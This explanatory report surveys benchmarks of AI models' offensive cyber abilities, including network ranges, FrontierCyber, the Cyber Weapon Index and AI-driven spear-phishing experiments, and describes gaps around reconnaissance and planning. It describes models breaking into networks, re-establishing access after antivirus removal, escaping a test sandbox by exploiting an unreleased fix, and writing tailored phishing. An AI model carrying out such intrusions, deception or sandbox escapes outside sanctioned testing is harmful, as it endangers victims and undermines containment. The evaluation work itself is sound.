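Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to finish The Last Ones. In April, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although the first published figure was 2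 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at each one about 96 percent of the time to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and about 98 percent of the time to finish in 6 of 10. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so these figures are only illustrative. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance as an explanation for the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

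When a model gets stuck in a chained test, the testers learn nothing about how it would do in the later phases, a problem that separate tasks avoid. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from such a result whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the long task. The limit on computing effort also affects results, because AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point.

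Neither range has defenders who respond to an attack, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks. It expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models and plans new ranges with monitoring and incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends testing models against active defenders.

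### A benchmark with decoys and a simulated defender

Liu and colleagues divided an attack into reconnaissance, web exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting, and built tasks for the middle two. The web tasks use 15 real applications with 110 flaws, including 18 undisclosed flaws, 56 public ones and 36 that the researchers added. The post-exploitation tasks use eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested. Without hints, it succeeded on an average of 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the post-exploitation tasks over three attempts.

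The researchers repeated the tests with two levels of hints to measure how much supplying a phase of the attack changes the results. In the web tasks, the first level tells the model which pages have flaws, and the second adds the type of each flaw. In the post-exploitation tasks, the first level gives a map of the network, and the second gives specific weaknesses, sometimes including where to find leaked passwords. With more hints, GPT-5.5's score rose to 33.0 percent on the web tasks and 46.3 percent on the post-exploitation tasks. The first level of hints alone raised the web score of one of the six models by almost 22 percentage points.

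That fits the main cause of failure on the web tasks, insufficient exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away. A benchmark that starts a model at the vulnerable page removes much of this difficulty and will give higher scores for what may look like the same exploitation task.

The 16.1 percent is a share of all the listed flaws, and an attacker may need only one. In its three attempts combined, GPT-5.5 proved 31 flaws across 12 of the 15 applications. It could not necessarily have entered 12 networks, because some flaws only expose data and would not give an attacker a foothold. But the score excludes real flaws outside the list. The models found several of those, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

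Liu and colleagues describe the post-exploitation tasks as starting from a foothold, but without hints the model gets only the address of an entry machine and may have to break into it first. Of the 156 machines, 43 are on an attack path and 113 are decoys, so the model has to choose which ones to spend time on. This is a small version of target selection, although the organization is given.

Some machines restart during the test, so a model that doesn't keep a way back in loses its progress. This is a better test of persistence than the isolated task that Missotten and colleagues criticized in AutoAttacker. Some networks run antivirus software, and in a few an AI agent defends the network and reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. The model earns credit by leaving a marker on each machine it controls, with a separate marker for administrator permissions. A model that is noticed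 may lose progress, but stealth itself isn't scored, so a quiet intrusion earns the same credit as a noisy one that reaches the same machines.

The models were better at recovering from antivirus software than at avoiding notice. When the software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and regain access, but they kept triggering decoy services and leaving warnings in the logs. They also spent many steps on machines with no weakness. In one failed attack, they were meant to find passwords in the company's wiki and use them to reach its source code. They broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords, so the failure came after a successful exploit, when they had to judge what was worth looking for.

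### Real products with no planted flaws

FrontierCyber uses real systems with no prepared attack route. Each challenge has an objective and a fixed starting position with set tools, information and time. The objective might be to run code on a server, read the messages on a phone or keep access after a restart. Irregular sets the objective before the run but does not tell the model which flaw to look for, and may not know of one. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it can reach only by achieving the objective. Some challenges deliberately use older software with known flaws, so not every success is a new discovery.

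Irregular also looks for evidence of partial progress. For example, it installed an app with a unique name on one phone. A web browser has no legitimate access to the list of other apps on the phone. If the name appears in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). The table groups their success rates by the difficulty Irregular predicted before any model ran.

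| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on easy challenges than on medium or hard ones. Below the elite level, the predicted difficulty was therefore a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for these two models. This is a drawback of using real systems, because nobody knows in advance how hard the easiest route is, or whether there is one. Irregular revises its difficulty estimates after seeing the solutions and advises interpreting results across the whole set of challenges.

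Real systems also change, so scores from different times may not be comparable. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives that model 19 successes out of 197. The later score of 34 out of 226 does not mean that the model improved, because the set of challenges was different and finding a flaw is no longer a discovery once the flaw is public. Irregular accepts comparisons only between models tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

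In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol did a kind of research that most benchmarks leave no room for. It had to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. It read the software's code repository and noticed a fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, which the installed version did not yet have. The model worked out an attack and captured the flag five hours after the merge. The developers released the corrected version four days later. Reading a repository is closer to passive reconnaissance than scanning an address is, but the model received credit only for the escape.

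The challenges also leave out some defenses. GPT-6 Astra ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its separate set of short tasks includes avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average on the other two kinds of task, network attacks and vulnerability research, so stealth did not improve along with the rest. Irregular did both assessments with OpenAI, which made the models.

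### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's index is the average of two scores out of 100. The vulnerability score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The intrusion score measures progress through seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and objective. Booz Allen runs the intrusion test with and without a working login. It checks the results against network traffic and security logs, so an unsupported claim of success earns no credit.

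Booz Allen's stages leave out weaponization, delivery, and command and control, which are among Lockheed Martin's seven, and three of them are ATT&CK tactics for work inside a network. Booz Allen defines reconnaissance as actively scanning and gathering information about the target, and the last stage as gaining control of the network, typically as its administrator. An intruder with that control could steal or destroy data, but the model gets no credit for doing so. None of the stages corresponds to resource development, although the vulnerability score covers a small part of it, since finding flaws is a step towards building one's own exploits.

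In the first results, from September 2026, Booz Allen ranked Claude Mythos first of 18 models, with 80 points. Booz Allen wrote in its summary that one model could carry out the full attack, but listed four models in its table as having reached the final stage. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found this confusing and concluded that full marks require a model to reach the final stage reliably. The scores support his reading. Claude Opus 4.8 got 50 points for intrusion without going beyond credential access, while GLM-5.2 reached the final stage and got 47. The score seems to reward steady progress over an occasional complete attack, so it does not show how far a model can get at its best.

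Booz Allen ranked the models by testing each with an attacker's machine and no supporting software. Claude Sonnet ranked 15th, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, but it performed about as well as Claude Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, which connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from errors. This result weakens the ranking, and Booz Allen recommends assessing the whole system instead of the model alone. Liu and colleagues and Irregular both test models with supporting software, so a model's position in the index may not match its position in their results.

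Sanabria's other criticisms are about cost and defenses. Booz Allen gave no costs, and he thinks that even a five-figure sum per attack might put criminals off. Some attempts seem to cost much less. AISI's figures put a full-length run of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones at about $85, although that model never finished the range. Sanabria also assumed that nothing in Booz Allen's network tried to stop the attack. Booz Allen calls the network defended and mentions intrusion-detection sensors, but it describes them as a source of evidence for the scores, and sensors that only record an attack do not make it harder. Booz Allen (2026) released the index alongside a product for defending against autonomous attackers, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

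The index had grown to 30 models by 28 October 2026, when Booz Allen (2026) last updated it. Claude Opus 5 now leads and gained administrator control in every attempt, both with and without a login. Booz Allen places three models at the level of a full autonomous attack, and in September it predicted that most models would reach that level within six months. The best intrusion score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 with GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack without special authorization from their providers, so their results reflect their safeguards and don't measure their ability to carry out an intrusion.

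### The target, the goal and the attacker's equipment

Compared with the benchmarks that Missotten and colleagues audited, the ranges put far more weight on moving through a network and using information found on one machine to reach another. FrontierCyber adds flaws that nobody prepared for the test. But in all of these tests, someone other than the AI chooses the organization or product to attack and the purpose of the attack.

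Irregular defends this choice as realistic, because an operator attacks a specific system with a specific goal. That is plausible for a spy whose superiors assign the target. It fits criminals less well, since many, as Sanabria notes, look for the simplest attack and the quickest way to get paid. A criminal who finds one network too hard can try another, so a model that fails against an assigned target might still be useful to them. Ranges with built-in flaws err toward overstating a model's usefulness, because they guarantee a way through.

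Testers also have a practical reason to fix the target and the goal. If two models chose different targets, their success rates would partly reflect that choice, and the testers could not easily tell which model was the better attacker. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of longer scenarios, tests planning and recovery from failure within an attack, but the testers still supply the scenario.

The tests also supply the attacker's equipment. Liu and colleagues give each model a machine loaded with attack tools and short instructions for using them, Booz Allen gives each one an attacker's machine, and Irregular sets the tools and access in advance. None of the scores depends on whether a model can rent a server, open accounts under a false name or keep them from being shut down. One FrontierCyber challenge comes close to testing this kind of preparation by requiring the model to build a malicious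 website. However, the test environment opens the page automatically, so the model does not have to find a victim or persuade anyone to visit.

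## Reconnaissance and resource development: what is tested and why so little

Hacking benchmarks test little reconnaissance beyond scanning and very little resource development. Most of the evidence on the untested parts comes from experiments in which researchers had an AI system look people up and then emailed those people.

### Two kinds of reconnaissance

A scan returns technical data about a machine the attacker has already chosen. Researching organizations and people requires searching the open web, telling apart people with the same name, and judging which facts will be useful later, such as who handles payments and whom that person trusts.

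In benchmarks, "reconnaissance" usually means scanning. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tests three language models and three agents on deliberately vulnerable machines. The paper describes its tests as spanning the full life cycle of an attack and sorts the tasks into seven categories, which it calls ATT&CK tactics. The reconnaissance category consists of network scans, queries to a file-sharing service and database searches with wildcards. None of these requires a model to look up a person or a company. The paper also classes simple reconnaissance as basic knowledge, the lowest of its three levels, which is reasonable for a scan but not for research on an organization.

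### Phishing experiments on people

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or file, or giving away a password. Spear phishing is tailored to its recipient, so it depends on research about that person. Researchers can test this by having an AI system look someone up and write an email based on what it finds, then recording whether the person clicks.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing on 101 volunteers from university campuses. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing. For about half of them, GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five sources and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email.

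The researchers judged 88 percent of the profiles correct and sufficient. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described someone else. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email.

In a much larger field test, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed 7,741 employees of a German university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). They gave their system only the email addresses, and it found public information on 4,010 of the employees. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware read the first five search results for each address, wrote a profile, chose a sender from a prepared list and composed the email.

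| Type of email | Clicked in the 2024 experiment (%) | Clicked in the 2026 field test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12 | 4.1 |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7 |
| Tailored by people | 54 | 24.2 |
| Tailored by AI | 54 | 10.0 |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56 | Not tested |

The AI system matched human experts in the first experiment but did less than half as well as a human in the second, partly because the humans wrote very different emails. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research jobs and sent it to their whole group of 25. In the field test, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email. The equal rates in the first experiment therefore don't show that AI researches people as well as an expert does. The field test is the fairer comparison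 because the human and the AI system worked from the same kind of public pages. But it used weak models, and in a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models did.

The 2024 experiment also supplied part of the reconnaissance, because the volunteers' affiliation and field made it easy to find the right person, even when the name was common. The researchers graded the profiles their own tool had made. With about 25 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for a 54 percent click rate is about 35 to 72 percent.

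Two papers from 2026 still use the 54 percent figure. The journal version of the experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues), repeats it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper on modeling cyber risk, cites it as the result of automating both reconnaissance and outreach.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. This probably overstates the effect, because everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, while most people who received a generic one did not. Among 600 people who had public information but received generic emails, about 6 percent clicked. Tailoring less than doubled that rate.

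About 12 percent of people with short or medium profiles clicked on AI-tailored emails, but only about 6 percent of those with long profiles did. With more material, the models paraphrased more and strayed further from the profile, so the emails became less specific. People with a large public presence may also be warier, although they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than the others. A benchmark that gave credit for the amount of information gathered would have rated the least effective profiles highest.

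*When LLMs Go Online* (2024) scored the research separately from the emails. Up to 95 percent of the personal data its AI agents retrieved on their targets was correct (a precision of 0.95). *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, breaks down what appear to be the same results into 95.9 percent accuracy for email addresses and 71.4 percent for phone numbers. Facts like these are easy to check, but finding them shows little about whether a model can tell which colleague or project to mention to make a message believable.

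A large phishing experiment can test how well AI writes emails without testing reconnaissance. For example, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails on about 9,000 university employees. Czybik and colleagues classify work of this kind as generic phishing because the emails were not tailored to individuals.

### How much personal details help

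In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how much research on a target helps an attacker, but did not test a model's ability to do that research. They asked 180 US workers for their name, workplace, job and responsibilities, as well as a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone to all of these facts. The participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

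Each added level of detail raised the rating by an average of 2.4 points and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 percent. The odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Participants found an email more believable when the details fit their role and routine, and became suspicious when details were wrong, vague or unsuited to email.

These results seem to conflict with the field test, where people with longer profiles clicked less. But Francia and colleagues' participants supplied the facts themselves, and the researchers decided which ones GPT-4o received. In the field test, the models had to find relevant facts on web pages and decide which to use. Personal details can therefore help an attacker even if a model is bad at choosing them. People may also misjudge what they would do with a real email.

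### Open-source research without a target

Open-source intelligence is research using publicly or commercially available information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of how AI performs such research or related work and found no standard open benchmark for comparing systems. More than 20 of the studies mention invented information as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. The rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce.

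The closest thing to a benchmark is *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which comes from defenders. Its tasks are based on the daily work of security analysts at a large technology company. A model has to decide which articles about security incidents deserve attention, search for further sources on an incident and write parts of a report. The tested models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, found most of the relevant articles but also accepted many irrelevant ones, and they had trouble telling correct information from incorrect.

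An attacker researching a company needs some of the same skills. But the benchmark starts from an article about an attack that has already happened, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out how a company is organized or which employee to approach.

The results also suggest that knowledge questions are a poor substitute for testing the tasks themselves. Palmieri and colleagues note that GPT-4o scored 91 percent on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, while human experts averaged 72 percent. On the analysts' tasks, however, no model met analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or for report quality.

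### The parts of resource development

Resource development has three main parts, which existing tests cover very unevenly.

| Part | Examples | What tests measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Exploits, malware | Finding flaws and writing exploits | Buying tools; keeping malware working outside a laboratory |
| Infrastructure | Servers, web domains | Almost nothing | Renting, configuring and replacing them |
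| Accounts and personas | Email accounts, invented identities | Whether a message from an invented sender convinces people | Opening accounts and keeping them in use |

Benchmarks cover capabilities best, partly under other names. ExploitGym scores models on writing exploits, and Google DeepMind's benchmark includes malware tasks. But a test that focuses on a single working exploit never requires a model to decide whether to write a tool, buy one or use something already on the victim's machine.

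None of the phishing experiments tests a model's ability to set up infrastructure, even though the infrastructure affects their results. Czybik and colleagues configured the web domains and the mail server themselves, and they exempted the server from the university's spam filter so that the emails would arrive. When they ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's filters, the filters flagged only one. But they note that defenders could have blocked the campaign by sender name, because many emails shared the same ones. A real attacker would have to replace senders and domains as defenders blocked them.

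Participants in the 2024 experiment most often gave the sender as their reason for suspicion. Heiding and colleagues sent the emails from their own domain, so the AI system's click rate partly reflects the researchers' choice of domain.

Tests of personas mostly measure how convincing they are. Czybik and colleagues wrote the sender identities in advance, each with a name, affiliation and job, and a model only picked one to suit the recipient. Francia and colleagues let GPT-4o invent the sender. Their participants found emails more convincing when they came from a named person who mentioned a real coworker than when they came from a department. Because GPT-4o chose the sender for each email, other differences between the emails may explain part of this result.

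In *When LLMs Go Online*, people judged up to 93.9 percent of posts by AI agents to be authentic. A persona that convinces people in one post or email may still fail in a long operation, which requires accounts that pass a platform's checks and a history that withstands scrutiny.

### Ability and willingness

Some tests measure whether a model agrees to help with an attack. Meta's CyberSecEval benchmarks include tests of both willingness and ability. For the third edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) sent models requests for help with cyberattacks and examined the responses. The models generally refused the most serious requests. Each test used a single request, with no further attempt to get around a refusal.

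A table that sorted a refusal benchmark's requests by ATT&CK tactic would show which requests a model refuses, not which attack phases it can carry out, even though it would look like the coverage tables for hacking benchmarks. A model might refuse every request about malware and still be able to write it, or agree to help and produce something useless.

For the phishing part of CyberSecEval 3, Wan and colleagues used versions of their Llama 3 models without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not lower the scores. They do not mention using such versions of the competing models, so those models' scores may reflect refusals as well as ability.

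In this part, the model being tested chats with a second model that plays the victim and tries to persuade it to install malware or reveal company secrets. Four people graded a sample of the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90 and Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62, both close to the grade for moderate persuasion. Another language model generated the victims' profiles, including their jobs and interests, so the test measures persuasion but not skill at researching a target.

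Refusals are especially uninformative about reconnaissance. Heiding and colleagues report that models never refused to research their targets, although most refused an explicit request for a phishing email. They think safety measures work less well when a model acts as an agent with tools. Another likely reason is that people often look each other up for ordinary purposes, so a request to do so is weak evidence of bad intent.

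### Why these phases are hard to score

Reconnaissance is harder to score than capturing a flag, which is either correct or not, because many different profiles of the same company could be equally useful to an attacker. Testers could build a mock company, plant facts about it, and score a model by the share it finds. This would also give every model the same target without involving real people.

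Such a company would be expensive to build well. Its employees would have no history on the real web, so the testers would need to imitate a search engine. They would also need to add people who share the employees' names, outdated pages and irrelevant material, or the task would be too easy. Counting facts also rewards quantity, which did not help the models in the German field test. Wan and colleagues' generated victims are much cheaper and allowed 250 test conversations per model, but the model receives the profile, so it has nothing to find.

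Another approach is to have graders judge the research against written criteria. Heiding and colleagues' three-point scale records whether a profile describes the right person and contains enough information, but not whether an attacker could use that information. More detailed criteria take up experts' time, while simpler automatic scoring can give worse work a higher score. When Chen and colleagues tried a common method that counts overlapping words, a sparse summary scored higher than a detailed one that analysts preferred, so the team had experts grade the reports' accounts of attackers and causes for accuracy, clarity and completeness.

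Language models can do some of the grading at a lower cost. In CyberSecEval 3, a model's scores correlated strongly with those of the four human graders (r = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This result comes from only ten test cases for each of five models. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are equal, since a model that always scored one point higher than the humans would correlate perfectly with them.

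A grader can miss poor research when the writing is fluent. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used AI models to write about 18,000 phishing emails based on 200 public Instagram accounts, but sent none of them. Three language models scored the emails, with human checks. In a separate user study, participants judged the AI-written emails more personal and more believable than real phishing emails.

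Yet the profiles contained only eight or nine distinct names, places and similar items on average, while the emails contained between 17 and 50. The models had made up most of the items in the emails and carried over only one or two facts about the person. A grader who sees only the email might give credit for research that never took place. To avoid this, the grader would have to check each detail against the person's account, which takes longer and requires access to personal data.

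Testers can't lawfully let a model research strangers and deceive them as a criminal would, and asking for consent changes what they measure. Francia and colleagues told participants everything, so they could use the names of real coworkers, but they could measure only what people said they would do. Heiding and colleagues observed real clicks by withholding the purpose of the emails, but their volunteers had signed up for a study and described themselves in advance.

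Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment as part of the university's mandatory security training, without asking for individual consent but with the approval of data protection officers and the staff council. They had to review every email before sending it and warn employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. Partly because of privacy requirements, they also ran small models on their own machines instead of using stronger commercial ones, so the AI system they tested was weaker than one a criminal could use.

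Missotten and colleagues give phishing as an example of an attack that is hard to simulate reliably. They add that campaigns lasting several months make results harder to reproduce. This particularly affects reconnaissance, because a fact may become useful only long after the attacker finds it.

Testers can judge research by whether it helps with a later step, as the phishing experiments do with clicks. But clicks also depend on the writing, the sender and the recipient's mood. To isolate the effect of the research, testers could have the same model write emails from its own profiles and from profiles compiled by an expert. The difference in clicks would show how much the model would gain from better research. Liu and colleagues did something similar for intrusions by giving models hints about where the flaws were.

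This design needs many participants because the differences may be small. To detect a rise in the click rate from 10 to 12 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, testers would need about 3,800 people in each group. The German field test sent AI-tailored emails to 3,310 people in total. Simulated recipients would remove the limit on numbers but might not react as people do.

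For infrastructure and accounts, testers could build imitations of a hosting company or an email provider and check whether a model can set up what it needs there. They could then use that setup in a simulated attack to see whether it works. The main drawback would be a lack of realism. Real attackers probably have much of their difficulty with payment, identity checks and shutdowns, and companies have good reason to keep their fraud controls secret, so testers may struggle to copy them. An imitation without such controls would mostly test whether a model can follow setup instructions.

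Experiments on people also take so long that their results describe old models. Francia and colleagues published their experiment in September 2026, but its emails were written by GPT-4o, which Heiding and colleagues had already used in 2024. Testers can run a new model on a hacking benchmark within days of the model's release.

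## Target selection and operational planning

In all the tests described so far, the testers choose the target and the goal. A real attacker, or whoever directs one, has to choose both, put the steps in order, divide time between them, and decide when to change course or give up. A coverage table shows a low number for a neglected phase such as resource development, but it has no row for this operational planning, so it doesn't show the gap.

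### Why a phase audit misses planning

The kill chain counts choosing a target as reconnaissance, so a benchmark task labeled "reconnaissance" may require a model to choose a target or only to scan one. The other six stages describe one intrusion against one target, and none covers decisions about the operation as a whole, such as whether to continue it.

ATT&CK's definition of tactics excludes planning. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which explains how MITRE builds the catalogue, defines tactics as "short-term, tactical adversary goals during an attack". Stealing a password fits that definition, but choosing which company to attack happens beforehand, and abandoning an attack isn't a goal within it.

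Coverage shares can't show whether a benchmark tests target selection or operational planning, because they are calculated only across existing labels and neither activity has one. If a benchmark had the same number of tasks for each of the 15 current tactics, each tactic's share would be 6.7 percent. An auditor would find no gap, even if the testers had chosen every target and told the model what to do next at every step.

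Happe and Cito found that benchmark designers typically map their tasks onto a scheme such as ATT&CK but do not show how much of the hacking discipline the benchmark covers. Even if they measured coverage against ATT&CK, they would miss planning, which ATT&CK leaves out. Strom and colleagues, who helped develop ATT&CK, warn against treating it as a checklist.

### The planning tactics in PRE-ATT&CK

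MITRE once had categories for some of this work, in the PRE-ATT&CK catalogue that it published in 2017. Infosec Institute counts fifteen tactics in it, including three that concern planning:

- Priority definition planning: the attacker identifies the topics and questions to investigate.
- Priority definition direction: the attacker collects and assigns the requirements for answering those questions.
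- Target selection: the attacker narrows strategic goals down to a specific target.

The two priority tactics use the vocabulary of intelligence agencies and fit a state-sponsored group better than a lone criminal. Target selection fits both.

MITRE removed PRE-ATT&CK in version 8 of ATT&CK, released on 27 October 2020, and replaced it with two new Enterprise tactics, reconnaissance and resource development. The page for one of the old planning tactics, MITRE's *Priority Definition Direction*, now carries only a notice that its content has merged into the Enterprise catalogue. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* lists 12 techniques for reconnaissance and 9 for resource development and describes them as often serving "to support targeting", but neither tactic covers setting priorities or choosing a target.

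ATT&CK's purpose probably explains the omission. MITRE compiles it from observed behavior so that defenders can detect and stop attackers, and an attacker's planning decisions leave no trace in the victim's network. A copy of the old catalogue's data kept by CIRCL, a computer-security center in Luxembourg, includes a technique in which an attacker studies a target's security habits to identify targeting options. According to its entry, common defenses can't detect the technique because defenders have no access to information outside their own view. Dropping such categories does defenders little harm. Benchmark designers who borrow the catalogue repeat the omission, even though they can see everything a model does, often including its stated reasoning.

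### Proposals to extend ATT&CK

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues called for new ATT&CK categories that cut across the existing tactics. They had sorted the recorded activity of users banned by Anthropic, and every action fit somewhere in ATT&CK, but it had no entries for how the riskiest users connected those actions. The missing behaviors include an AI agent running a whole attack from stage to stage, changing its approach in real time, acting without human intervention, and selecting targets by itself.

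The main example is GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign. It used about as many techniques as many medium-risk users did, but an AI agent carried out much of the work. This supports a category for orchestration, meaning the coordination of many steps into one operation. It is weaker support for a category on autonomous target selection, because people set the campaign's strategic direction.

An AI company can observe planning more easily than most defenders can, because it can read what users ask its models to do. That makes Anthropic's proposal more practical than it would have been in 2020. But if only AI companies can see a behavior, a victim's security team can't use a label for it, and outsiders can't easily check how often the label applies.

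Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was discussing such changes with MITRE. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK added entries for AI-enabled methods but no planning tactic, though a category that cuts across tactics would not have to be a tactic itself.

An earlier addition, a technique called "Query Public AI Services", comes close to the subject. According to the security website Hermes Codex, version 19 introduced it in April 2026 for attackers who consult public AI models for target research and operational planning. The label records that an attacker asked for help, but not what the attacker decided or whether the plan was good. It also describes a person using a model, so it doesn't fit a benchmark in which the model is the attacker.

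### The parts of planning

"Planning" is too broad to score as one ability, so the table divides it into six parts and gives, for each, an example of what a test could measure.

| Part | What the model decides | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among targets | Which organization or machine to attack | How the chosen target compares with the best one available |
| Ordering steps | What has to come first | Steps attempted before their preconditions were met |
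| Allocating effort | How much time to spend on each target | Share of the budget spent on targets the model could break into |
| Staying undetected | Which actions are too noisy to risk | Alerts raised before the model reached the goal |
| Changing course | When an approach has failed | Commands spent on a route after it proved to be a dead end |
| Stopping | Whether to continue at all | Whether the model quits once the goal is achieved or out of reach |

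Designers often have a good reason to remove these decisions. Happe and Cito describe a benchmark that first used a training machine with several vulnerabilities. The models always took the same simple routes, which left the other vulnerabilities untested, so the benchmark's creators switched to a separate machine for each class of vulnerability. This made the benchmark a better test of exploitation, but the models no longer had to choose a route.

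### Forty services to choose from

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), first presented as CyberExplorer, is the benchmark closest to a test of target choice. It puts 40 vulnerable web services from CTF competitions and collections on one virtual machine, each with one flag. The agent isn't told which services are there or what is wrong with them.

The researchers tested six models, with fixed limits on cost and steps for each service. In the table, a service counts as worked through if the agent solved it or used up its chances. The last column shows the number of correct flags divided by the number of services worked through.

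| Model | Services worked through | Flags submitted | Correct flags | Correct flags per service (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 13 | 11 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 8 | 8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 8 | 7 | 22.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 40 | 7 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 7 | 5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |

Rani and colleagues call the ratio in the last column exploration efficiency. It is their closest measure of how well a model allocates effort. They report 64.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't match its 11 correct flags from 40 services. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first by both the reported figure and the flag counts, but the reported figure makes its lead look far larger.

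The models also had much less to choose than the design suggests. In the agent system that the researchers supplied, a first agent scans the machine and a program puts every service the scan finds in a queue. Teams of agents then work through the queue, several services at a time. The queue sets the order, which hardly mattered because most models got through all 40 services. Giving up is also partly automatic, since the system marks a service as a dead end if the agents have found nothing serious after a set number of attempts. After three agents have failed on a service, another model can suggest a new direction.

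The model has more freedom within a service. It reviews its progress after using 50 and 80 percent of its budget, and it can ask for more budget up to four times. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 40 rounds of interaction and Qwen 3.5 about 346, but Opus found more flags.

The results therefore mostly measure exploitation across many services. But the scoring system works with any agent, so other researchers could test an agent that picks its own targets under a budget too small to attack all 40. Its choice would still be narrower than a real attacker's because every flag counts the same, so the agent would only have to judge which services are easy, without weighing ease against value.

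CTFExplorer's task labels also leave out choosing among targets, the ability Rani and colleagues set out to test. They sorted the 40 tasks by stages of an attack and found reconnaissance in 14, exploitation in 23 and persistence in 2.

### Orchestration in CyScenarioBench

Irregular's longer scenarios cover planning inside an organization the testers have already chosen. According to *CyScenarioBench*, the designers study the decisions attackers made in real incidents and the constraints they faced, then turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to a goal that shows what each step requires. They then build a new environment around the tree. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorize them.

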